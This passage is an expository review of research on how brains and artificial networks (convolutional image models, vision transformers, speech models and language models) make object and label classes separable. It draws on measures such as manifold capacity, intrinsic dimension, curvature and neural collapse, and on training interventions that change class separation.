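The earliest IT responses already contain a lot of usable information. Hung and colleagues decoded object categories with 70% accuracy from 256 sites, using a single 12.5-millisecond window that began 125 milliseconds after the image appeared. A typical site produced no spikes in that window. The time between image onset and this response is too short for a signal to reach IT, return to V1 and travel forward again before the object can be decoded, but it allows fast loops within an area or between neighbouring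 areas.

Hung and colleagues used isolated objects. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) found in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical* that, for many challenging images, a linear readout of IT could identify the object only late in the response. Feedforward networks lack recurrent circuits, which are loops in which neurons send signals back to earlier stages or to other neurons in the same area. Their top layers predicted about 50% of the image-driven variance in the earliest IT responses, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared.

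The delay suggests that recurrent processing continues to untangle difficult images after the first signals arrive. But a slower feedforward route could also produce a delay, and the networks' poor predictions show only that those networks lack something the brain has. In monkey IT, tolerance to size and position appears before tolerance to rotation and changes in viewpoint.

A purely feedforward account is therefore incomplete even for brief glimpses. Most of the macaque experiments also test only what Kar and DiCarlo call core object recognition, in which images appear in the central 10 degrees of vision for less than 200 milliseconds. With more time, a person can move their eyes, attend to a hidden part and combine several glimpses.

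## Measurements inside image-recognition networks

Researchers can read every unit in every layer of an artificial network, whereas a brain recording covers only a small sample of neurons. They can also compare the trained network with a copy that still has random weights. Most of the detailed layer-by-layer measurements date from 2012 to 2023 and concern small models or convolutional networks designed in the 2010s. Newer measurements on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to combine them, don't all fit the same pattern.

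### Digits and faces in two-layer models

Bengio's group ran an early test of the idea that deeper layers unfold class manifolds. Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues (2012), in *Better Mixing via Deep Representations*, studied models that generate images through a long series of small random changes. In pixel space, such a sampler tends to get stuck in one class, because the way to another class leads through images that look like nothing at all. They proposed three linked hypotheses:

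1. A sampler that works in a deeper layer moves between classes more quickly.
2. Part of the reason is that deeper layers disentangle the factors behind the data.
3. Disentangling unfolds the manifolds, and it also enlarges the share of the space that stands for plausible images.

Swapping black and white in a picture changes nearly every pixel, so a sampler in pixel space will almost never do it. If a deeper layer has one unit that represents this swap, a sampler working in that layer only has to change that unit.

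The models were deep belief networks and stacked autoencoders, each with only two hidden layers of 512 to 1,024 units. The researchers trained the layers one at a time without labels. The data were MNIST digits and face images of 48 by 48 pixels.

To test for unfolding, Bengio and colleagues averaged the representations of an image and its 200th nearest neighbour, then converted the result back into pixels. Averaging two faces in pixel space could produce two overlapping mouths, while averaging them in the second layer produced one. For an image and its nearest neighbour, averaging in the second layer looked no different from averaging in pixel space. Between digits of different classes, the straight path in pixel space went through implausible shapes, while the path in the second layer switched almost directly from one digit to the other. On faces, samplers in the second layer also visited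 more classes in a run of the same length. Random noise added to the second layer did less damage to the images, which supports the idea that plausible images fill more of that space.

This is better evidence for the larger volume than for flatter manifolds. The tests did not measure curvature directly. They all converted points back into pixels with the model's own decoder, and a decoder trained on faces may turn even a poor midpoint into something that looks like a face.

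If a sampler can move between classes more easily, a classifier might also confuse them more easily. Bengio and colleagues tested this with a linear SVM and found that its error fell as they added autoencoder layers to the input, mostly with the first layer. On digits, the error was 8.3% with pixels alone, 2.0% with the first layer added, and 1.7% with the second added as well. On faces, it was 33.5%, 25.4% and 24.8%, and the last difference is well within the margin of error. Each added layer also gave the SVM more input features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the layers.

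### Capacity from pixels to the last layer

In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020), Cohen, Chung and colleagues measured manifold capacity in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They used two kinds of manifold. In the first, each manifold consisted of photographs from one ImageNet class, and they used five different selections of 50 classes. In the second, each manifold consisted of warped copies of a single photograph, such as shifted or sheared ones, and they used 64 photographs at a time.

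At the pixel layer, capacity was no higher for real classes than for photographs grouped at random. Most of the increase occurred in the last layers, where capacity was about ten times higher for real classes than for random groups. For the most strongly warped images, capacity grew almost a hundredfold from the pixels to the last layer. In networks with random weights, capacity barely rose above its pixel-layer value, so the gain depended on training and not just on the architecture.

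In AlexNet, for the highest-scoring 10% of images in each class, manifold dimension started at more than 80 and ended at roughly 20. The radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Putting these rounded values into the approximation α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D shows how much each change contributes to the change in α.

| What changes | Dimension D | Radius R | Approximate capacity α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (early values) | 80 | 1.4 | 0.019 |
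| Radius only | 80 | 0.8 | 0.032 |
| Dimension only | 20 | 1.4 | 0.076 |
| Both | 20 | 0.8 | 0.128 |

The lower dimension alone gives about 60% of the final capacity, and the smaller radius alone gives 25%. Cohen and colleagues made a similar comparison by replacing the manifolds with balls. Balls with the measured dimension, but with the radius kept at its pixel value, reached 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. Balls with only the measured radius showed little improvement. The final capacity of 0.128 is far below 2, the capacity for single points, so these manifolds had shrunk but not collapsed to points.

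The manifold centres became less correlated through the layers of the trained network, but not in the untrained one (apart from an initial drop for warped images). When the researchers randomised their positions, capacity rose, especially in the first layers, where the correlations were strongest. The fall in correlations therefore explains another part of the gain in capacity.

The network's steps often had opposing effects. Rectifiers usually reduced the radius and the correlations but raised the dimension. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a small patch, lowered the radius and dimension but usually raised the correlations. In the trained networks, convolution, rectification and pooling together tended to lower all three. This fits the older proposal that selective and tolerant steps have to alternate, but it also shows that alternating them with random weights is not enough.

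After the networks' first layers, the directions in which different manifolds varied became less aligned, whereas DiCarlo and Cox had imagined aligned manifolds. This is unsurprising in networks trained only to name objects.

### Intrinsic dimension rises before it falls

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, used distances between nearest neighbours to measure dimension, the number of directions in which images can vary. They studied 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In the VGG and ResNet families, the dimension of a single category's images rose to between 100 and 120 about a third of the way through the network, then fell steadily. For images from all categories together, the dimension at the last hidden layer was about 12 in ResNet-152 and 25 in AlexNet. In an untrained VGG-16, the dimension hardly changed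 from layer to layer.

The early rise in dimension may have little to do with classes. Ansuini and colleagues added a random amount of brightness to each MNIST digit, which greatly stretched the data along one direction. The measured dimension of the pixels dropped from about 13 to 3 because brightness now dominated the distances between images. A small network trained on these digits removed the added brightness in its first layers, so the dimension rose before it fell. With the original digits, the dimension did not rise first. Cagnetta and colleagues also warn about stretched coordinates, and in their artificial hierarchy the dimension fell steadily from the first layer to the last.

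A manifold can have a low intrinsic dimension and still be curved. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the intrinsic dimension was about 18, but capturing 90% of the variance took about 200 straight axes, whereas a flat 18-dimensional surface would need at most 18. Ansuini and colleagues concluded that networks make classes linearly separable by lowering the dimension, and that flattening may not be a general goal.

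One of their controls weakens the first half of that conclusion. They trained the small MNIST network on shuffled labels until it made no errors on the training images. Its final linear readout had therefore separated the random classes, yet the dimension grew considerably in the second half of the network. So a network can separate its training images without lowering their dimension. The dimension seems to fall when the images in each class share something the network can learn.

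### Animals and artefacts before breeds and models

ImageNet's classes belong to broader categories. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) used this hierarchy to study the order in which the classes and categories separate. They passed 90,000 training images from 300 classes through ResNet-152 and looked for clusters, regions where the images lie close together.

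| Layer | Main clusters |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Light images and dark images |
| 34 | One single cluster |
| 97 to 142 | Mostly animals, and mostly artefacts |
| 145 | Some groups of related classes, such as dogs, insects and four-wheeled vehicles |
| 152 | Roughly one cluster per class |

Training did not use the labels "animal" and "artefact". The early split was rough, though. The clusters scored 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no match with the two categories) to 1 (a perfect match).

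Individual classes then appeared abruptly. At layer 142, 10% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own class, and about ten layers later 72% did. Other ResNet and VGG networks also changed sharply near their final layers. The change was more gradual on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST digits of varying size and position, so how sharp it is probably depends on the number of classes and how they relate to each other.

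Measuring by nearest neighbours can make untangling look more sudden than it is for a linear readout. In the middle layers, a few very plain images, such as a blob on a uniform background, were close to almost every other image. At layer 34, one image was among the nearest neighbours of 75,663 others. But on a measure based on linear similarity, the layers became steadily more like the output, starting early in the network. A weighted sum may therefore detect a class long before its images become each other's closest neighbours.

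During training, networks also learn broad categories first. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to imitate a ResNet-50's predictions on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. After one pass through the training data, errors already tended to confuse one natural thing with another, or one man-made thing with another. The unequal sizes of the two groups explain part of this pattern.

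### Collapse at the end of training

Researchers often keep training a network after it classifies all its training images correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase in 480 networks from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families, on seven image data sets. They found four changes in the last layer before the readout:

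1. The images of each class move towards the mean of their class, so the variation within the class approaches zero.
2. The class means become equally far from the overall mean, with equal angles between them. For C classes, the cosine of each angle approaches −1/(C − 1), which is as far apart as C equally spaced directions can be. Three classes form a triangle with angles of 120 degrees at its centre, and ten classes have angles of about 96 degrees.
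3. The readout's weights for each class line up with the mean of that class.
4. The readout ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

The first change is collapse in the strict sense, and it separates the classes by discarding everything else about the image. But these measurements cover only the last layer and only training images, so we can't conclude from them that earlier layers discard pose or position, or that new images land as close to the class mean as training images do.

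Full collapse would also erase similarities between classes, because two breeds of dog would be as far apart as a dog and a teapot. The ResNet-152 that Doimo and colleagues examined had not fully collapsed. In its output layer, related animals still lay close together, in an arrangement resembling a biological family tree.

### Curvature rises sharply at the output

Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, found that manifold curvature rose overall from input to output in six VGG and ResNet architectures, each trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If the networks flattened their manifolds step by step, curvature would fall from layer to layer. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the average curvature was 0.00016 at the pixels. It rose steeply in the first block, stayed roughly level through most of the network, and then jumped to 3.0 at the output. Untrained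 networks showed a different pattern, and in those from the VGG family, curvature fell almost to zero in the later layers.

They propose that images of the same class gather in sharply curved peaks near the end of the network, and that this makes the classes easier to separate. The final jump in curvature counts against this explanation because, in ResNet-18, it occurs across the last linear layer, and a linear layer cannot untangle classes. It can, however, magnify an existing bend. For example, stretching the shallow curve y = x²/10 tenfold vertically gives y = x², whose curvature at the bottom is ten times as high.

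The measurement also covers only very small changes to an image. To estimate curvature, Kaufman and Azencot made 1,024 near-copies of each image by removing different combinations of its faintest components. A manifold could curve sharply along these changes and still be fairly straight as an object turns or moves.

Their results also cast doubt on using dimension to infer curvature. Ansuini and colleagues had inferred that the manifolds were curved from the gap between their intrinsic dimension and the number of straight axes needed to describe them. Across the layers of ResNet-18, this gap did not track the measured curvature. The gap can show that a manifold isn't flat, but it is a poor measure of how sharply the manifold bends.

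### How classes separate without flattening

The two interlocked rings from Ren and Lim's proof show why the curvature and separability of classes can rise together. Each ring has a radius of 1, and their centres are 1 apart, so no plane can separate them. If a network shrinks each ring around its own centre to a radius of 0.1, a plane halfway between the centres separates them. The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, so each ring's curvature rises from 1 to 10. Each ring is still a complete circle, and a linear readout can still recover the horizontal and vertical position of any point on it.

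A network can also make classes separable without shrinking their manifolds. The crumpled sheets that DiCarlo and Cox used to represent two faces would become separable, with all their folds intact, if a network added one new coordinate that was 0 for every image of one face and 1 for every image of the other. A hyperplane can separate two classes if they don't overlap along one direction, whatever shape their manifolds have in the other directions.

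The measurements in convolutional networks are consistent with each other because capacity can rise without manifolds straightening. Manifolds can instead get smaller, extend in fewer directions or move apart. Shrinking a manifold without changing its shape raises its curvature, so part of the increase in curvature that Kaufman and Azencot measured could come from changes in scale.

### Vision transformers

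Recent vision transformers untangle many classes very well in their final representation, even when they learn without labels. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model with seven billion parameters that learned from images alone. Linear probes trained with labels on its features classified 99.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 96.0% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, and averaged 93.0% over twelve data sets that include car models, aircraft and bird species. By comparison, the linear classifier that Zarka and colleagues trained on raw CIFAR-10 pixels got 39.5% right.

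Good separation doesn't require straighter paths in these models either. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* measured how sharply the path of successive video frames turns in each layer. In a standard vision transformer and in one trained without labels, the paths were more curved than in the pixels, and curvature increased consistently through the layers. In CrossViT, a transformer that splits into separate pathways, one pathway reduced curvature below the pixel level, but the output was again more curved than the pixels after the pathways recombined. The study measured paths through time rather than whole class manifolds, so it provides only indirect evidence about flattening within a class.

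Early transformer layers can become worse at separating classes as training goes on. Fröhlich and colleagues fitted linear probes with the true labels at five depths of a small, efficient vision transformer every ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). At first, accuracy rose at every depth. Later it kept rising in the deeper blocks but fell in the early ones. This happened in versions with 4, 8 and 12 blocks on CIFAR-100, and in a 12-block version on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. In ResNet-50, separability increased throughout training.

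This decline happens over time within a layer, so classes could still become easier to separate from one layer to the next. It does show that, unlike the patches of cortex in DiCarlo's proposal, the early blocks were not each optimized to make the classes as separable as possible. Because the blocks were trained jointly, the early ones may have lost some separability in exchange for features that later blocks could use better. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that the decline occurs because transformers have to learn to use local image structure, which is built into convolutional networks. They did not test this explanation.

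Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, looked inside the blocks of another vision transformer. For each class, they searched for a hyperplane that keeps all the images of that class on one side, along with as few other images as possible. If the class has n images and at least m others always remain with them, its score is

s = 1 − m/n.

A score of 1 means that a hyperplane separates the class from all the others. If even the best hyperplane that keeps all 500 images of a class on one side leaves 50 images from other classes there too, the score is 0.9. The measure is directional because the reverse task, keeping all the other images on one side and excluding the class, can give a different score.

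Wei and colleagues proved that a linear layer leaves this score unchanged as long as it doesn't merge any points, so when an activation function follows such a layer, any improvement must come from the activation function. They tested this on all Tiny ImageNet training images, in the part of each block where a linear layer expands the representation and GELU then transforms it. The table gives the number of classes, out of 200, for which their search found a perfect hyperplane. Fractions for the untrained network are rounded averages over five searches.

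| Epochs of training | Block 1, before and after GELU | Block 2, before and after GELU | Blocks 3–12, before and after GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 65 | 8 → 99 | 16–47 → 101–111 |
| 20 | 6 → 177 | 174 → 177 | 177 → 177 |
| 200 | 7 → 177 | 173 → 177 | 177 → 177 |

Each hyperplane the search finds proves that a class is separable, but the search can miss hyperplanes that exist, so the true counts could be higher. In the trained network, the first GELU made at least 177 classes perfectly separable, and the next eleven blocks did not increase that count. Even without training, GELU gave perfect hyperplanes for about half the classes in most blocks. Separating one class from 199 others is also easier than sorting classes under random labels.

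These results seem to conflict with the falling accuracy in Fröhlich and colleagues' early blocks because the two groups tested separation on different images. Wei and colleagues required the hyperplane to separate the images used to find it, while Fröhlich and colleagues tested their probes on images the probes had not seen. An early layer can spread its training images out enough for a perfect hyperplane to exist, but that hyperplane can still place new images on the wrong side. Once a class scores 1, the measure can't register any further widening of the gap around the hyperplane, so the later blocks may still change the classes even though the count stays at 177.

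## Measurements inside speech and language models

Speech and text arrive in sequence, so a network can separate their classes over time as well as through its layers. Researchers measured manifold capacity in speech networks in 2019 and in language models in 2020. Newer studies have tracked how classes separate over the course of a model's written reasoning, and one traced how a model arrives at a linearly separable decision.

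### Words gain capacity and speakers lose it

A recording of a spoken word belongs to several classes at once, including the word, the sounds in it and the person speaking. In *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2019) tested which of these classes a network separates. They trained one convolutional network to recognise words and another with the same architecture to recognise speakers. They then computed the capacity for 50 words, each spoken by 50 people, and for 50 speakers, each saying 50 words.

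Word capacity rose with depth in the network trained on words, especially in the last layer. It did not rise in a network with random weights or in the one trained on speakers. Speaker capacity rose in the network trained on speakers but fell below the untrained level in the one trained on words. The same architecture can therefore separate a class or tangle it further, depending on the training task.

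The other model, Deep Speech 2, turns sound into letters and never receives labels for whole words. Its capacity still rose for letters, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), words and parts of speech, and in the final layers it was highest for words. Speakers became more tangled because their manifolds spread over more dimensions, while the radius stayed about the same. A probe might still find the speaker's identity along a few directions, so lower capacity does not show that the network erased it.

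Stephenson and colleagues also measured each of the short time steps in which Deep Speech 2 processes a recording, and found that words were well separated only briefly, near the moment when they occurred. Far from that moment, word capacity was no higher than for points with no class structure. Near it, capacity peaked at 3.6 times that level, compared with 1.4 times when they pooled the features from all time steps.

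### Filling in a missing word

BERT, a language model from 2018, learned by filling in blanks in sentences. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou, Le and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT's representations of blanks with its representations of visible words, and repeated the analysis on several related models.

A blank looks the same at the input whatever word is missing, so BERT has to separate the possible words by their context. Capacity for the missing words rose through the layers, as it did by a similar proportion for parts of speech and for types of name, such as people and places. Visible words were easiest to separate at the input, where each word has its own code, and their capacity fell as later layers mixed in information from neighbouring words.

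Ambiguous words were an exception. When Mamou and colleagues selected visible words that can serve as at least three parts of speech, capacity for parts of speech rose through the layers and was highest in the middle ones. The input does not determine whether such a word is a noun or a verb, so the model has to infer this from context. Together with the speech results, this suggests that networks mainly untangle distinctions that their task requires and that are not already easy to read from the input.

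For ordinary visible words, a linear probe for parts of speech became more accurate with depth when it trained on 80% of the examples, but less accurate when it trained on 10%. Mamou and colleagues suggest that the different uses of each word moved apart, which helps a probe with plenty of training data, while the words as a whole became more tangled, which lowers capacity.

### Separation first, alignment later

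Many later language models can pick up a classification task from examples in the prompt. Given eight film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", for instance, they can label a ninth. To choose its next token, the model multiplies its final activations h by a fixed output vector E for each token in its vocabulary. If only the two labels matter, it answers "positive" when

(E_positive − E_negative) · h > 0.

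The model's output is a linear readout with a fixed direction, whereas a probe can choose whichever direction works best. Suppose positive reviews have activations (t, 1) and negative ones (t, −1), where t varies for unrelated reasons. The second coordinate separates them perfectly, but if the model's output direction is (1, 0), its output depends only on t and is right half the time. Rotating the activations by 90 degrees would fix the errors without making the classes any more separable.

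Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, proved that a model's accuracy on two labels cannot exceed that of the best hyperplane through the origin. The model reaches this limit when the hyperplane's direction matches the output direction and no other token outscores both labels. They tracked separability, measured by probe accuracy, and alignment with the output direction through seven models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. In the early layers, probe accuracy rose quickly while alignment stayed low. Then probe accuracy levelled off and alignment rose sharply. Adding examples to the prompt improved the models' answers mainly by improving alignment, with little effect on separability.

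Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, found the same order in Llama-3-8B when it judged film reviews, sorted news by topic and sorted questions by type. Separability peaked in the early to middle layers, while the activations lined up with the correct label's output vector only in the final layers.

So in these models, much of the later processing aligns already separable classes with the output. In the image networks that Cohen and colleagues studied, by contrast, capacity rose mostly in the last layers. Capacity and probe accuracy are different measures, though, so the later layers of a language model may widen the gap between classes without raising probe accuracy.

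### A spike before each written answer

In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Their main model was Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, which has eight billion parameters and weights that anyone can download.

One task was to evaluate nested logical expressions such as ((True and False) or (True xor True)), where "xor" gives True if exactly one of its two inputs is True. Both inner brackets are False, so the whole expression is False. The full task had 256 expressions, each a tree with five levels and 31 operations. The model had to solve the operations in a fixed order, writing a heading, the logic and the result for each. It got 99.2% of the final answers right this way, but only 59% when it had to answer immediately. Guessing would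 give 50%.

The other task used 256 short descriptions of applicants. One applicant is 41 and earns $63,000, so he meets the criteria "age at least 40" and "income at least $60,000". Rules then combine pairs of criteria with "and" or "or", and a last rule combines the results into a decision. The model has to find each fact in the text and compare it with a threshold before applying the rules. It made no errors on this task when it followed a fixed format.

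The fixed format let Chun, Polo and Chung compare the same moment in different texts, such as the colon after "Result", just before the model writes the answer. At each moment, they took the activations from all 256 texts and split them into two manifolds by the correct value of one intermediate answer. They then computed the manifolds' capacity using these actual labels instead of averaging over random ones. For 256 unrelated random points, the capacity would be about 0.016.

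In layer 20, the capacity for an intermediate answer began to rise as the model wrote out the inputs to the operation that produced it. Capacity peaked just before the model wrote the answer, then fell almost to the random baseline. When the model later used the answer in another operation, capacity rose again, but less than before. Probe accuracy also peaked at the first use, but stayed above 90% while the model worked through the next two operations.

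The first spike is partly unavoidable, because a model that is about to write "True" or "False" correctly has to separate the two cases by its last layer. The second rise is more informative. To test whether it came only from preparing to write the earlier answers again, Chun, Polo and Chung had the model replace the logic with asterisks. Capacity for the earlier answers still rose when the model needed them. Those answers were still visible in previous lines, so the test does not show that the model can work without written results.

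A probe can still read the answer between the two peaks, so the fall does not mean the model has lost it. A transformer can also use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens. Chun, Polo and Chung found that the more the model attended to an earlier answer, the higher that answer's capacity tended to be (a correlation of 0.72 for direct inputs to the current operation).

They propose that the model saves space by making only the answers it currently needs easy to separate. The activations spanned only about ten dimensions throughout the reasoning, which supports this. Lack of space is a weak explanation if we consider only this task, because 31 answers need at most 31 directions and the model has thousands. But the model also has to represent everything else about the text, so space could still matter.

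The directions that separated the two inputs to an operation, one for the left input and one for the right, were similar throughout the tree. This fits a model that applies the same local procedure at each step. DiCarlo's account describes a single pass through a series of stages, whereas a reasoning model makes a new pass through all its layers for every token it writes, and each pass can build on answers already in the text. Separation can therefore be temporary and spread over many written steps, so no single pass has to untangle the whole problem.

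Chun, Polo and Chung found similar rises and falls in three other models, although two of them often gave wrong answers:

| Model | Task and format | Final answer correct | Every step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | Logic, fixed format | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Logic, fixed format | 96.9% | 94.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Logic, fixed format | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | Applicants, free sentences | 83.2% | 77.0% |
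| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Applicants, free sentences | 64.8% | 43.4% |

The pattern does not depend on exact wording, but it may still depend on instructions that divide the problem into steps, because even the free-sentence version required one line per decision, in a set order.

### How a model finds the end of a line

Capacity measurements show when classes become separable but not how. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains much of the mechanism for one task in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict whether the next token is a word or a line break. It gets no direct information about how many characters each token contains, so it has to compute how much room is left on the line and whether the next word fits.

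Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's early activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. In the first layer, several attention heads (units that each gather information from selected earlier tokens) produced almost straight lines, but the sum of their outputs was curved. The network therefore bends this representation early on, whereas under DiCarlo and Cox's proposal it would flatten a curved representation.

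The curve makes it possible to compare two numbers with a dot product, the operation that attention heads use to decide where to look. A circle shows the principle in a simpler form:

1. Place the current character count i at angle iδ and the line width k at angle kδ. Their dot product is cos((k − i)δ), which is largest when the line is already full.
2. Rotate the count by a further angle εδ. The dot product becomes cos((k − i − ε)δ), which is largest when ε characters remain. The same rotation works for every line width.
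3. Combine several heads with different values of ε. A head that peaks at 11 remaining characters gives the same score for 5 and 17, but another head can tell these cases apart.

If the character count and line width, i and k, lay along a straight line instead of on curves, their dot product would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak at any particular difference between them. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that twist the character-count curve until it lines up with the line-width curve at a fixed offset. Sets of about three such heads give a precise estimate of the space remaining on the line.

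Near the end of the network, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions. If both used the same direction and added up, 3 free characters and a 7-letter word would look the same as 7 free characters and a 3-letter word. With perpendicular directions, a hyperplane separates the two cases, so a linear readout can decide whether to break the line. Gurnee and colleagues computed such a hyperplane from average activations and tested it on real text. Given one position before a line break and one before a word, it ranked them correctly 91% of the time.

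They also changed the activations to check whether the model uses these representations. Removing the six-dimensional count from an early layer mainly harmed predictions where a line break came next. Replacing one count with another changed whether the model broke the line. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in some listings of code changes, made certain attention heads attend less to the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. These tests support a causal role for the count, but some steps remain unexplained, including how the model estimates the line width from several earlier lines and how it handles words made of several tokens.

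T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) partly reproduced the study in open-weight models. Most models had a smooth curve for position in the line, though the layers where it was clearest came later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Size did not explain which models learned the task. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% of line breaks correctly, while the larger GPT-2-XL predicted 19.7%. T-Tech did not test whether attention heads twist the curves. It also used a single line width of 150 characters, so the number of characters written always determined the number remaining, and its probes could not distinguish the two.

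### When separable representations act non-linearly

The last step in deciding on a line break is a simple linear comparison, but a model can also use separable representations in more complicated ways. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how the open-weight OLMo-2 models represent instructions such as "state whether or not this animal can fly". Hyperplanes could separate the representations of different instructions, even when the wording varied.

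Bigoulaeva and colleagues then copied these representations into a run of the model that had received the question without the instruction. Copying from two layers at once often helped the model much more than expected from the effect of copying each layer alone. In one case, copying layers 3 and 7 together worked well, but copying either one alone had little effect. A linear probe on either layer could therefore identify the instruction without showing how the model combines the two layers' representations.

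### Larger models and open-ended reasoning

Yang and colleagues studied models with up to 70 billion parameters, but those models date from 2023 and 2024. Chun, Polo and Chung tested no model with more than 20 billion parameters, and the detailed account of line breaks covers one of Anthropic's smaller models. None of these studies measures the largest models of late 2026. It is unknown whether those models also separate intermediate answers only briefly, or whether their wider layers keep many answers separable at once.

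Open-ended reasoning is also harder to measure, whatever the model's size. The capacity calculation requires many texts that reach the same intermediate question at a recognisable point, and the correct answer for each. Two attempts at a mathematical proof or a computer program may share no intermediate steps, so researchers would first need a way to match their steps.

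## Experiments that change how far classes are separated

Networks that classify well usually separate the classes well, but this doesn't prove that more separation would improve classification, because good training could produce both. Researchers can test the link by changing the training objective, the labels or the training examples. Each of these changes affects more than separation, so the experiments rarely isolate the effect of separation itself.

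### Training directly for capacity

Yerxa, Kuang and colleagues (2023) turned manifold capacity into a training objective in *Efficient Coding of Natural Images using Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations*. The full capacity calculation is slow and incompatible with gradient descent, so they treated each manifold as an ellipsoid. Capacity then depends mainly on the sum of the ellipsoid's standard deviations along its axes, and a smaller sum gives a higher capacity.

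The method needs no class labels. Each manifold consists of altered copies of a single photograph, and training has three steps:

1. Pass the copies of each photograph through the network and scale every output to length 1.
2. Average the outputs for each photograph to find its centre.
3. Adjust the network to increase the nuclear norm of the centres, which is the sum of the singular values of the matrix whose columns are the centres.

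For two photographs with two copies each, the nuclear norm reaches its maximum of 2 when the copies of each photograph coincide and the two centres are at right angles. If the two copies of each photograph are at right angles to each other, each centre has a length of 0.71 and the norm is at most 1.41. The norm is also 1.41 if all four copies are at the same point. Increasing the norm therefore shrinks each manifold and spreads the manifolds out.

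After 100 passes through ImageNet, a linear probe on a ResNet-50 trained this way classified 72.1% of images correctly. This equalled SwAV, the best earlier label-free method in the comparison, while the others scored between 66.5% and 69.4%. Part of the advantage came from using eight copies of each photograph; with two, accuracy was 69.5%. The frozen features did slightly better than SwAV's on new data sets, with 91.4% against 89.3% on flowers and 73.6% against 72.1% on food.

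Whole classes became separable even though training only separated individual photographs. Yerxa and colleagues suggest this happened because photographs of the same class need similar changes to the network. As evidence, they found that gradients from two batches of the same class were more alike than gradients from batches of different classes.

This intervention shows that training for capacity can produce useful features. But the competing objectives also differ in other ways, so capacity alone may not determine the features' quality.

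### Separating meaningless classes

A network can also learn to separate groups that have nothing in common. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, shuffled half the labels in CIFAR-100 and trained a VGG-16 until it had memorised them. They then measured capacity for the mislabelled images, grouped first by true class and then by random label.

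When accuracy on new images was at its peak, capacity for the true classes rose through the layers, even though training was pushing the network towards the wrong answers for these images. Capacity for the random groups stayed near 0.04, the value for groups of 50 unrelated points. By the end of training, the last layers had separated the random groups and tangled the true classes again, while the early layers had barely changed.

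The delay occurs because images that share only a random label have little in common, so their contributions to the gradient mostly cancel at the start of training. Correctly labelled images of one class share features, which makes their contributions add up.

Stephenson and colleagues then reset the last convolutional layer to its weights from an earlier epoch and left every other layer as it was. The resulting network was more than 90% as accurate as the best one from earlier in training. This shows that much of the memorisation happens in the late layers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their geometry, since resetting a layer changes everything about its output. The experiment does show that separating the training labels more completely can make a network worse on new images.

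### Rewarding mixed classes in hidden layers

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, trained networks to mix the classes in their hidden layers. To measure "entanglement", they picked a random partner for each image in a batch, with nearby images more likely to be picked. If p is the chance that the partner has the same label, entanglement is the average of −ln p. It is 0 if every image's likely partners all belong to its own class, and about 2.3 if ten equally common classes are completely mixed.

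Classes can be entangled in this sense without being tangled. Suppose the points of two classes lie along two parallel lines, with neighbours on each line 1 unit apart and the lines 0.1 units apart. Each point's nearest neighbour can belong to the other class, even though a straight boundary separates the two classes.

Frosst and colleagues rewarded entanglement in every hidden layer while training the output to classify correctly. Average accuracy rose from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST, from 90.25% to 91.06% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), and from 89.71% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10. In a separate series of 64 CIFAR-10 runs, an automatic search that could reward or penalize entanglement settled on a strong reward.

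The two versions of each network differed only in this term, which makes the experiment one of the cleaner interventions. Frosst and colleagues propose that the reward makes hidden layers group images by features that several classes share. But the gains were small, and the networks were deliberately trained without any other protection against overfitting. Another method, such as randomly switching off units during training, might have helped just as much.

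Entanglement also rose when it was not rewarded. In the last block of an ordinary ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it first fell in every layer, then rose in all but the block's output layer. This is only an observation, but it fits the idea that a network benefits from separating the classes late.

### Correct answers close to the boundary

A network can classify nearly all its test images correctly even if most of them lie very close to the boundary between classes. Adversarial examples, images altered slightly to change a network's answer, reveal this. If changing each pixel by at most 0.02 changes the answer, the boundary lies within that distance of the original image.

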